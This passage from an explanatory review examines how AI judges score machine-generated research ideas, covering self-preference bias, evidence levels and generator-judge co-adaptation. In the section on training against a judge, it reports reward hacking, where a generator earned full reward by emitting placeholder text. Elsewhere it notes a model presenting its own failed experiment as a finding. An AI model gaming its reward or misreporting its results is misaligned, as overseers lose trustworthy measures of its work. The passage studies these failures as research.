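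Gottweis and colleagues then had four AI judges rank the outputs for all 15 goals, and all four preferred Co-Scientist. Two of the judges were Gemini models and two were OpenAI models, so the result does not depend entirely on Gemini favoring its own family. It could still depend on errors that the two companies' models share. Gottweis and colleagues say these evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

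Laboratory tests provided the most independent check of Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Across two rounds, researchers tested eight individual drugs on leukemia cells, and four reduced the cells' viability. In a liver fibrosis study, Co-Scientist proposed three targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring activity in lab-grown liver tissue. These results show that Co-Scientist can produce hypotheses that pass a first experimental test. They provide little evidence about its Elo ratings, because experts chose the candidates from the top of the ranking. To test the ratings, researchers would also need to try some low-ranked hypotheses and see whether they fail more often.

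### Where IdeaScientist's 14-point lead comes from

IdeaScientist has three main agents. One looks for a weakness that existing methods share, another looks for a mechanism in a different field that might fix it, and the third writes the proposal. Liu and colleagues built all three on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The same base model also reviews the drafts. Its scores made up more than half of the training reward, and it scored the final proposals.

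The test used 277 machine-learning papers from 2026. Each system received the problem that a paper addressed, but not the paper, and could search only earlier literature. IdeaScientist scored 74.6 out of 100 overall. DeepScientist, an automated research system, scored 60.6, the highest among open-source competitors running on the same model.

The overall score is the average of a novelty score and a quality score, and the novelty score is the average of three measures. We can therefore calculate how much each measure contributes to the lead.

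| Measure | IdeaScientist | DeepScientist | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | Contribution to lead over DeepScientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty against all papers | 67.3 | 57.6 | 68.3 | 1.6 |
| Novelty against earlier papers | 68.3 | 58.5 | 70.4 | 1.6 |
| Transfer from another setting | 70.9 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 9.3 |
| Proposal quality | 80.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 1.5 |

About two-thirds of the lead comes from the transfer measure. Liu and colleagues call it "in-domain" novelty, but it is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a proposal adapts a mechanism from a different problem setting. IdeaScientist's second agent has instructions to look for such mechanisms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored higher than IdeaScientist on every other measure but finished 5.9 points behind overall.

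Using a different AI judge would probably produce much the same lead, because the scoring rubric overlaps with the generator's instructions. Giving points for borrowing from another field does not measure how good the resulting ideas are, though borrowing may well be a good way to find ideas.

Training against the Qwen judge probably matters less. The untrained version of IdeaScientist already scored 73.5, so training inflated the score by at most 1.1 points, unless it also made the ideas worse. Two of the three main parts of the reward also compare the output with a human paper, which limits how far the model can drift toward whatever Qwen scores highly. Liu and colleagues list other recent systems that take their rewards from debates between models or from paper-specific rubrics.

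They also ran a blind human comparison on 50 of the test papers, with two annotators and only systems that used Qwen. The annotators preferred IdeaScientist by a statistically significant margin to every outside system except DeepScientist, the rival in the 14-point comparison. The human results therefore don't clearly support that comparison, but they don't show that the two systems are equal either, because a test of 50 papers can easily miss a moderate difference.

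### Levels of evidence and selection budgets

Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations of automated research by the strength of the claims they can support:

- **L1, surface plausibility:** the output looks right.
- **L2, task correctness:** it passes defined checks on defined inputs.
- **L3, process-grounded competence:** checked evidence about the process explains how the system did the work.
- **L4, human- or utility-calibrated performance:** the results relate to the judgments of a defined group of people, or to practical benefits.
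- **L5, scientific contribution:** the work advances its field and has suitable validation.

Most of the studies they classify are at L2, and none is at L5, which they treat as a goal for future evaluations. They caution that the levels are a guide to interpretation, not a validated scale, and that their survey is selective.

Among ideation studies, they place AI Idea Bench at L2. For each of 3,495 target papers, the benchmark gives a system the papers that inspired the target and checks whether the generated idea matches the published one. Scideator's user study is at L4, but its 22 researchers rated their experience of using the tool, so a study can reach L4 without showing that the ideas are any good.

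By these definitions, an Elo rating from the generator's own model is hard to place above L1, since a win means only that one idea looked better to the judge. The human part of the MotivGraph-SoIQ evaluation could support an L4 claim, though only about what its raters preferred. Among benchmarks, LiveIdeaBench does not let a model judge its own ideas, while IdeaBench has GPT-4o rank generated ideas against a real paper's idea. IdeaBench reports that some incoherent ideas scored well.

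Zhang and colleagues also argue that a comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates each side produced and how it chose among them. In the 2024 study, each human participant wrote one idea, while the AI system chose from thousands. The comparison may be fair for someone deciding which to use, but it does not show that the model's typical idea is better.

The effect of extra attempts is easier to see where a computer can check the answer. MLE-bench tests AI agents on old machine-learning competitions, and one agent reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts. With the same model and eight attempts, it succeeded at least once 34.1% of the time. When a paper on idea generation doesn't report how many attempts its system had, readers can't see this real advantage or the inflated scores that can come with it. To interpret MotivGraph-SoIQ's results, for example, a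 reader needs to know how many ideas the mentor rejected for each one it accepted, and how much filtering the rival systems did.

### Why developers use AI judges

Developers mostly say they use AI judges because the alternatives take too much time, labor or money. Lei and colleagues describe manual evaluation as slow, laborious and subjective. Gottweis and colleagues say that testing hypotheses in the laboratory on a large scale is infeasible. Liu and colleagues say that carrying out an idea is expensive, and that the result depends on the skill of whoever implements it as well as on the quality of the idea.

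These are good reasons to use AI judges for most of the scoring, but people could still review a reasonable sample. At the $25 per review that Si and colleagues paid, two reviews of each of IdeaScientist's 277 test proposals would cost about $13,850, and two reviews of each proposal in a sample of 50 would cost $2,500. Comparing nine systems would cost nine times as much. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained each of their three agents on 320 H100 processors. Finding enough qualified reviewers may be harder than paying them, especially for ideas that span several fields.

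Cost is an even weaker reason for using the generator's own model as the final evaluator, since another model can do the same job for a similar price. Liu and colleagues had already run four other AI judges as a cross-check. They chose Qwen as the main judge because its rankings agreed well with the others' and it showed little preference for its own model family. This is useful evidence against family bias, but the agreement could also come from mistakes that all five judges share.

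The other common argument is that AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Liu and colleagues had two experts score 50 proposals, and the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. Because an average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's scores, a third expert as reliable as the first two would have an expected correlation of about 0.63 with that average. The AI judges did somewhat worse than this, though with 50 proposals the difference is uncertain.

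Agreement can also come from easy distinctions between systems. A selector needs to judge individual ideas correctly, but a judge that recognized only which of the nine systems were generally better could score fairly well on the 50 proposals without being able to pick the best idea from any one system. Zhang and colleagues report this pattern in research on long scientific answers, where good agreement about systems can hide weaker agreement about individual answers.

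A judge can also be adequate on one criterion and little better than guessing on another. Lei and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on ICLR papers that reviewers had praised or criticized, measuring how often it scored a praised paper above a criticized one. It did so 68% of the time for novelty, 57% for motivation and 53% for experimental design, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the MotivGraph-SoIQ tournament averages its verdicts on all three with equal weight.

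## Experiments on whether judges favor their own model family

When a model scores its own ideas above a rival's, it may be overrating them, or they may be better. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output above equally good output from elsewhere. Family preference is the same tendency toward output from related models, usually from the same developer. A gap in raw scores is not enough to demonstrate either, because an experiment has to separate the preference from real differences in quality.

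### Two judges and two generators

The simplest control uses two models, A and B, each as both generator and judge. Let sAB be the average score that judge A gives to generator B's ideas, with the judge's letter first. The contrast is

(sAA − sAB) − (sBA − sBB).

The first bracket is A's lead over B in judge A's scores, and the second is A's lead in judge B's scores. Here is an invented example on a ten-point scale.

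| | A's ideas | B's ideas | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.8 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Judge B | 6.9 | 6.7 | 0.2 |

Judge A scores A's ideas 0.8 higher than B's, and judge B also scores A's ideas higher, by 0.2, so the contrast is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Judge A's scores alone would give a self-preference estimate of 0.8, because they leave out judge B's preference for the same ideas. Judge A is more generous than judge B, but this cancels because it raises both of the scores judge A gives.

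Suppose each score is the sum of the ideas' true quality, the judge's general leniency, and a bonus, fA or fB, if the judge is scoring its own model. Judge A's scores then give model A's true lead plus fA, and judge B's give the true lead minus fB. The contrast is therefore fA + fB, which doesn't show how large each bonus is. In the example, judge A could have a bonus of 0.6 and judge B none, making the true lead 0.2, or both could have a bonus of 0.3, making it 0.5. Blind human scores for the same ideas could distinguish these cases.

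The contrast can also be positive without any favoritism. If A's true lead is 0.4, but judge A spreads its scores twice as widely as it should and judge B spreads its scores half as widely as it should, the table is the same.

A legitimate difference in the judges' criteria is harder to rule out. Suppose developer A trains its models to value detailed experimental plans, and developer B trains its models to value simple methods. Each generator will tend to write what its own developer's judge rewards, so the contrast will be positive even if neither judge responds to who wrote the text. Whether judge A is wrong then depends on whether detailed plans lead to better research, which the four scores do not measure.

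A contrast of zero also does not show that the judges are unbiased. If both overrate A's ideas by a full point, perhaps because A writes longer proposals, the extra point appears in both leads and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The contrast detects only errors on which the two judges differ, and judges from rival companies share many of their errors.

### Recognition and familiar text

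Much of the interest in self-preference goes back to a 2024 experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng on news summaries. They tested whether models could recognize their own summaries and whether they scored those summaries higher than others. When they fine-tuned the models, the preference grew roughly in line with the ability to recognize the text. This suggested that a judge may favor its own output partly because it recognizes it. However, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment measured the preference by comparing a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for other text. A model that writes better summaries could look biased by that measure.

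Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler explanation the same year, based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a given model. They found that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own output usually has low perplexity under that model, so a judge would favor its own output even without recognizing it.

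If judges favor their own model family because they recognize its writing, hiding the source may be enough, which is one reason to rewrite all ideas in a common style. If they favor it because the text is familiar, a related model will probably show some of the same bias, because models with similar training data tend to assign high probability to the same text. A human idea phrased in a familiar way would also benefit, and a very unusual idea could lose points for being unusual.

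### Adjusting for human ratings

*Play Favorites* extends the two-by-two contrast to nine judges and adds human ratings. Spiliopoulou and colleagues, then at Amazon Web Services, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral models, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then judged all the answers, and the researchers fitted a regression of the form

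judge's score = leniency + b × human score + self bonus + family bonus,

with a further adjustment for each of the six qualities. The coefficient b allows a judge to use a wider or narrower range than people do. The self bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers from its relatives.

A simulated example in the paper, with b = 0.8 and a self bonus of 0.25, shows why the human scores matter. If two answers both have a quality of 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. But if the judge's own answer is worse by about 0.31, the two scores are equal, and a comparison of raw scores would miss the bias.

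In the real data, the two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and the smallest Llama model scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe many of these effects as small, but small effects could change the rankings because most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was 0.02, about the size of the bias.

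The main weakness is noise in the human ratings. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, although this measure can be misleading when most ratings are high. Noisy ratings make a regression under-correct for quality, so part of a strong model's real advantage can look like self-preference. This could explain some of the result for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models. It explains less well the result for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, or the bonus Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the much weaker Claude v2.

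The findings also held when the researchers replaced the human ratings with the average scores of AI judges from other families, and changed little when they controlled for answer length. For most models, self-preference was stronger on open-ended questions than on summaries, which is a reason to expect it in judgments of research ideas. But the summarization data were older, and developers may have trained the models on them.

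### Justified preference and weak judges

Skeptics argue that much apparent self-preference is either correct or the result of a weak judge guessing. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested the first possibility on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was right, the researchers could classify a judge's preference for its own answer as legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

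Models that were better at a task were generally better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. Strong models chose their own answers more often, but these choices were usually justified. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in a disagreement, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

Yet Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and its opponent's was right. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. If a judge's own answer were correct in 95 out of 100 disagreements and it always picked that answer, it would be right 95% of the time but wrong in all five cases where its opponent was correct. A judge that hardly compares the answers can therefore have a high rate of legitimate preference.

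The harmful cases matter most when choosing research ideas, because selecting the top-rated ideas favors those the judge overrates. Research ideas also have no answer key to reveal these cases. The finding that good generators make good judges is a reason to use strong models as judges, but it does not show that a strong model can identify which of its own ideas are mistakes.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether weak judgment explains why judges sometimes prefer their own worse answers. A model that fails a hard problem may also be unable to judge answers to it, and would then pick wrong answers no matter who wrote them. The researchers measured how likely a judge was to choose its own answer over a better reference answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference,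 and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

They applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The results varied widely between judges and tasks, as these examples show. The control rate is the first rate minus the reported difference.

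| Judge and task | Chooses its own inferior answer | Chooses another model's inferior answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
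| GPT-4, one set of news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The last row comes from a rerun of the 2024 summarization experiment, and it reverses the original conclusion. GPT-4 was much less likely to choose its own inferior summary than an inferior summary from another model. The reversal may be partly an artifact, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 favors text from its own family, a GPT-4 summary that it still rated inferior was probably particularly bad, and GPT-4 would have had good reason to reject it.

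The control may also be too strict for measuring family preference. It matches answers by whether they lost to the reference, regardless of who developed the models that wrote them. The substitute for a Qwen model's answer can therefore come from another Qwen model, and the subtraction then removes family preference along with the judge's general errors. Chen and colleagues did not test family preference either.

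Roytburg and colleagues make a strong case that earlier experiments overstated self-preference, but they do not show that circular evaluation is safe. When another model had written the inferior answer to a mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it 34% of the time. These were errors of judgment rather than favoritism, but if the same model selects the answers and then scores the winners, it may repeat its errors and inflate the result.

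The two papers also differ on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, especially if they had been trained to reason at length. With the extra control, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, including greater self-preference among Qwen models, so asking a judge to explain its reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias.

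### Differences among newer models

More recent work suggests that self-preference varies too much between models to support a general correction. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. They used only pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally, within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. A judge counted as preferring its own answer only if it chose that answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. The researchers then adjusted each judge's self-preference rate by subtracting the rate at which it chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

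Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the neutral models, chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, the same as its baseline rate for other models' answers. Its neutrality therefore probably reflects inconsistent choices more than fairness.

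Self-preference varied among models from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored its own answers by 22.6 percentage points and an earlier DeepSeek-V3 by 2.4, while DeepSeek-R1 disfavored its own by 9.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored its own answers in the Amazon study, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest negative self-preference in this one. The two studies used different methods, so the Claude results are not directly comparable. Still, the variation is a reason to test the specific model version used as a judge.

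Yang and colleagues use two AI judges to decide which answers are equally good. On deliberately difficult cases, those decisions agreed with human groupings 79.8% of the time. If the two judges underrate a model's answers, the model will seem biased when it correctly prefers them.

Some evidence also suggests that self-preference has not faded as models have improved. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, but judges' self-preference was one of only three that had strengthened. Each retest used the original setup, so any failure to control for quality would carry over. The overall trend is also compatible with large differences between models, like those Yang and colleagues found.

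### Swapping the judge in AlphaIdeaBench

Most of this evidence comes from summaries, general questions and problems with known answers. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by changing the judge while keeping the research ideas the same. The benchmark has 100 machine-learning tasks, half from calls for workshop papers and half from open problems listed in surveys. Each proposal has to fit a budget of eight weeks, four A100 GPUs, 200 GPU-hours, $200 of model use and 40 hours of annotation.

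The main judge, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scores each proposal from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities. Four concern validity, such as whether an experiment could disprove the claim, and four concern feasibility. The other four concern the novelty of the problem, method, insight and scenario, meaning the setting or constraints in which the method has to work. The overall score is the unweighted average of all 12.

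In one comparison, eight models wrote ideas using the same harness, the software that runs the steps of retrieval, criticism and rewriting around a model. The harness, CoI-Agent, arranges earlier papers into a chain of developing ideas, then drafts and criticizes a new one. Gemini 3.7 Flash came first with a score of 4.31, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was second with 4.13, and Llama 4 Scout was last with 1.84.

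When GPT-5 mini scored the same proposals, GPT-5.4 mini came first instead, so each judge gave first place to a model from its own developer. In the two-by-two contrast, with Gemini as A and the OpenAI models as B, the first bracket is 0.18. The second bracket is negative because GPT-5 mini ranked the OpenAI model higher, so subtracting it makes the contrast greater than 0.18.

Gemini's lead under its own judge comes entirely from novelty.

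| Score from the Gemini judge | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, average of four | 4.99 | 4.99 | 0.00 |
| Problem novelty | 3.34 | 2.97 | 0.37 |
| Method novelty | 3.38 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Scenario novelty | 1.87 | 1.28 | 0.59 |
| Insight novelty | 3.40 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Feasibility, average of four | 4.95 | 4.96 | −0.01 |
| Overall | 4.31 | 4.13 | 0.18 |

Both models score close to the maximum on validity and feasibility, so those scores can hardly separate them. Novelty scores also depend most on the judge's own sense of what counts as new, so small differences in taste could decide the winner.

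The two judges' full rankings of the eight models had a correlation of 0.83. If the only difference had been a swap of the top two, the correlation would have been 0.98, so other models must also have moved, or Gemini must have fallen further than second place. Unless there were ties, Gemini cannot have fallen below fourth. The judges disagreed about the best model, but both ranked Llama 4 Scout last.

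Zhou and colleagues also compared eight harnesses, all running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and CoI-Agent came first under both judges. Because Gemini wrote every idea in this comparison, a fixed bonus for Gemini text would not change the order, so the same winner would be expected even if one judge favored its own family.

But the correlation between the judges was only 0.81 for the harnesses, slightly lower than for the models, so the two judges evidently disagree a good deal even when neither has a family member to favor over a rival. The harnesses' scores ranged only from 4.02 to 4.31, so small differences could easily change their order. Even so, the reversal at the top of the model ranking could reflect the same ordinary disagreement.

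The judges also scored human-written papers differently. On papers from the conference ICML 2025, Gemini gave an average of 2.00 for scenario novelty and GPT-5 mini gave 3.10. For method novelty, Gemini gave the higher average at all three conferences in the study. A constant difference in scores would not change a ranking, but gaps this large suggest that the judges interpret the rubric differently. If GPT-5 mini applies a narrower definition of a new method, it might give Gemini's proposals lower scores even if their origin has no effect on its scoring.

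The harness may also have contributed. CoI-Agent criticizes a draft before finishing it, presumably with the same model that wrote the draft. If so, a Gemini critic reviewed Gemini's proposals before they reached the Gemini judge, while an OpenAI critic reviewed GPT-5.4 mini's. Each model may have revised its ideas toward what its own family's judge prefers.

One swap therefore suggests family preference but does not prove it. It also does not show which judge is biased, since Gemini might overrate Gemini's ideas, GPT-5 mini might overrate OpenAI's, or both might be happening. Each model wrote only one proposal per task and the main judge scored each quality once, so chance may also have affected the result.

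The existing proposals could provide a better test of family preference. GPT-OSS-120B, also from OpenAI, was among the eight models, and family preference predicts that it should gain under GPT-5 mini as well. A judge from a developer with no model in the comparison would show which of the two leaders keeps its lead when neither shares a developer with the judge. A model can rank first without a judge from its own developer. In the benchmark RQ-Bench, judges from two other developers both ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first.

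### How AlphaIdeaBench validated its judge

Zhou and colleagues checked the Gemini judge against human reviewers, using 600 papers from three major conferences. The reviewers had written comments but had not scored the four kinds of novelty separately, so Gemini 3.7 Flash converted their comments into scores from 1 to 5. In a separate pass, Gemini scored each paper from its title and abstract, and the researchers compared the two sets of scores.

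Gemini was thus both the judge under test and the source of the "human" scores. Suppose a reviewer calls a method "a sensible extension of earlier work", and Gemini converts this to a 3 when most experts would mean a 2. If Gemini also gives sensible extensions a 3 when it reads abstracts, the two scores will agree because Gemini was equally generous both times. The check still has some value because the comments contain human judgments. A fairer version would have people, or at least an unrelated model, convert the comments to scores.

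The published agreement is also weaker than it first appears. For problem and method novelty, the judge and human scores were within one point of each other on 94% to 97% of papers, but they matched exactly on only 43% to 58%. Both sets of scores averaged about 3. A judge that gave every paper a 3 would be within one point of every human score except a 1 or a 5.

The human scores also varied somewhat. For method novelty on the same sample of 200 ICLR papers, they averaged 2.65 in the comparison with Gemini and 3.11 in the comparisons with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Gemini's own average was 2.93, so it looks too generous against the first human average and too strict against the second.

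Even with a perfect conversion, the check could not show whether Gemini favors ideas that Gemini wrote, because it used conference papers. The 2024 idea-generation study also used conference papers to test its ranker.

### Preferring AI output to better human work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. After a November 2026 round with six recent models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. These tasks are closer to professional research than those in most of the earlier experiments, and people who know the job set the standard.

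Three explanations are possible. The models might favor their own text in particular, favor AI text in general, or fail to see what makes the human work better. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round that makes the last explanation plausible. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of model responses too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A model that misses such a flaw in its own experiment may well miss it when judging other work.

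A general preference for AI text is perhaps less likely than it once was. Queen and Zou classify the preference for AI-written abstracts over human ones as an expired finding, and it reversed direction in their fitted trend. But abstracts are short, and a judge may treat a research plan differently. To separate the explanations, the same models could compare the human work with output from other models that Epoch graded equally poor.

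Under any of the three explanations, an AI judge would distort the results of a contest between people and AI systems. Gemini judged one such contest, between Co-Scientist's hypotheses and researchers' guesses.

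## What happens when generators and judges are tuned to each other

A generator and an AI judge can become fitted to each other, a process called co-adaptation. It happens in three main ways. Developers can train the generator on the judge's scores, so that it learns to write what the judge rewards. A system can keep rewriting an idea until the judge approves it. Developers can also adjust the judge while looking at the generator's ideas, and stop when the verdicts seem right. All three can raise scores without improving the ideas, though only training changes the generator itself.

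### Training a generator on a judge's scores

An early system of this kind did reasonably well with human reviewers. In *LDC*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with three reward models, which scored ideas for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. The reward models were trained on conference reviews, although Llama 3 had to infer many of the scores from the text of papers and reviews. For the version built on Llama 2, training on these rewards raised novelty by 0.8 points in GPT-4's ratings and by 0.7 in human experts' ratings. However, turning up a control for novelty from 1 to 4 raised the novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 but lowered feasibility from 6.1 to 4.9.

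In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded ideas for matching real papers, on the grounds that language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. They had language models extract the research question, without its answer, from each of a set of papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the generator, a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, received only the question and wrote eight ideas. An AI judge compared each idea with the paper's abstract, and the reward was 1 if the core method matched and 0 if it did not.

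The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each idea's reward, then makes ideas with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. If one idea out of eight earns a 1 and the rest earn 0, its result is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, and each of the others gets −0.125. The rewarded idea therefore has the most influence on the update, even if the judge rewarded it by mistake. Salimi and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so little besides the judge limited what the generator could learn to write.

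A judge's preferences have less room to affect the result when it compares ideas with a real paper than when it scores their novelty. But a good idea gets no reward if the paper took a different approach. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may favor proposals that resemble existing work over more radical ones.

### Placeholder text that earned full marks

The generator still learned to earn rewards without writing good ideas. Some ideas became very long, some were vague, and others were very specific but irrelevant. In one case, the generator wrote only placeholder text such as "your answer here". The judge had the research question and the real abstract in its prompt. It filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this idea closely matched the abstract, and gave a reward of 1.

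The reward curve looked like that of a successful training run. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs, or passes through the training questions, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. Salimi and colleagues discovered the problem by reading outputs that had earned a reward of 1. Empty answers are easy to spot this way, but a fluent proposal that exploits a subtler weakness in the judge would be much harder to recognize.

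They tried more than fifty prompting strategies for the judge. To compare the strategies, they collected 177 generated ideas from their training runs, including some that had fooled earlier judges, and had seven experts decide whether each idea matched its paper. The final design uses three copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Two "analysts" break the idea and the abstract into technical parts and debate whether the core methods match, and an "evaluator" reads the debate and decides whether they do.

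In the table, precision is the share of accepted ideas that really match, and recall is the share of real matches that the judge accepts.

| Judge design | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with a yes-or-no answer | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Numerical text similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Several stages, modeled on peer review | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

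The final judge accepted no false matches, but it missed 70% of the real ones and was less accurate overall than the single prompt. This trade-off is sensible for training because a missed match slows learning, whereas rewarding a false match can teach the generator to exploit the judge's errors.

### What perfect precision on 177 cases can establish

The final judge's perfect precision is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge accepted so few ideas. The published figures imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were real matches and that the judge accepted about 17. With no mistakes in 17 acceptances, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true error rate is still 16%. At that limit, its precision would be 84%, about the same as the single prompt's.

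Salimi and colleagues also used the 177 cases to choose the judge, re-testing every change on the same cases. Choosing the best of many judges this way overstates how good the winner is, just as choosing the top-scoring idea from a pool does. Versions with two, four and six analysts all had a precision of 1.00, while a version with three had 0.962. There is no obvious reason why an odd number of analysts would be worse, and with so few acceptances the gap amounts to about one idea. A fresh set of labeled ideas would have given a fairer estimate of the chosen judge's performance.

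Precision also depends on how common real matches are. They made up almost a third of the test cases but are probably much rarer early in training. If 1% of ideas match their paper, and the judge accepts 30% of the matches and 1% of the non-matches, then out of 10,000 ideas it would reward 30 matches and 99 non-matches. About three-quarters of its rewards would be wrong. A judge that accepts 1% of non-matches would still have about a 30% chance of accepting none of the 121 in the test.

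Finally, the test cases came from generators trained against earlier judges, and training against a new judge can uncover weaknesses that none of those cases test. Fixing each exploit as it appears improves a judge, but a perfect score on past exploits is weak evidence that it will resist future ones. Scores from other evaluators are more informative because they measure the ideas the generator produces after training.

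### AI and expert scores for the trained generator

The final AI judge was a larger Qwen 2.5 model, from the same family as the generator. Salimi and colleagues chose it because its training data ended before the test papers appeared, so it was unlikely to recognize them. The shared family probably matters less than it otherwise would, because the rival systems also ran on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a general preference for Qwen text would benefit them all. The training reward also came from a different model than the final judge.

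A larger concern is that the trained generator wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel, while the untrained model, used as a simple baseline, had no selection step. The selection was meant to match the extra computation that some rivals use.

On the ICLR questions, the AI judge gave the untrained model's ideas an average of 3.77 out of 5 for novelty. The trained model averaged 4.14 with a single idea per question and 4.28 when it picked the best of ten, and the 4.28 is a gain of 0.51 over the untrained model. Experts rated ideas for 30 other questions, which PhD students had contributed from their research. Their average rose by 0.60, from 2.83 for the untrained model to 3.43 for the trained model with best-of-ten selection. The expert ratings support the claim that the whole method makes ideas more novel, but they don't show how much of the gain came from training,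 because the experts did not rate the trained model without selection.

The average feasibility score fell from 4.02 to 3.92 with the AI judge and from 3.29 to 3.13 with the experts. The experts also gave two of the six alternatives higher feasibility scores than the method, although the paper's abstract says the method significantly outperforms its rivals on feasibility, novelty and effectiveness.

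The AI judge's pairwise results look far more dramatic, with the trained model with selection scoring 5.00 for novelty and the untrained model scoring 1.15. Much of this contrast comes from rescaling. The researchers added up each system's wins and losses, then stretched the totals so that the best system in a run received 5 and the worst 1. The scores would still have been 5 and 1 if the best system had won 55% of its comparisons and the worst 45%.

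The AI judge and the experts disagreed more about the rival systems.

| System | Novelty, Qwen judge (ICLR questions) | Novelty, experts (30 other questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, own pick of ten | 4.28 | 3.43 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on example papers | 4.05 | 3.11 |
| Untrained Qwen | 3.77 | 2.83 |
| LDC | 3.89 | 2.62 |
| GPT Researcher | 4.10 | 2.47 |
| ResearchAgent | 4.12 | 2.46 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3.70 | 2.12 |

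The AI judge placed LDC, GPT Researcher and ResearchAgent above the untrained model, but the experts placed all three below it. Some of the disagreement may come from the different questions, and some from ideas that are unusual without being useful. For a question about detecting false statements by language models, ResearchAgent proposed combining "holonomic brain theory", measures of how concrete words are, and neural correlates of consciousness. An AI judge could easily give this mixture credit for novelty that an expert would not.

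The low expert score for LDC is also a reason to be cautious about LDC's own study, in which experts reported gains. The two studies used different questions and reviewers, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the earlier gains evidently did not carry over to this setting.

### A judge that learned from citations

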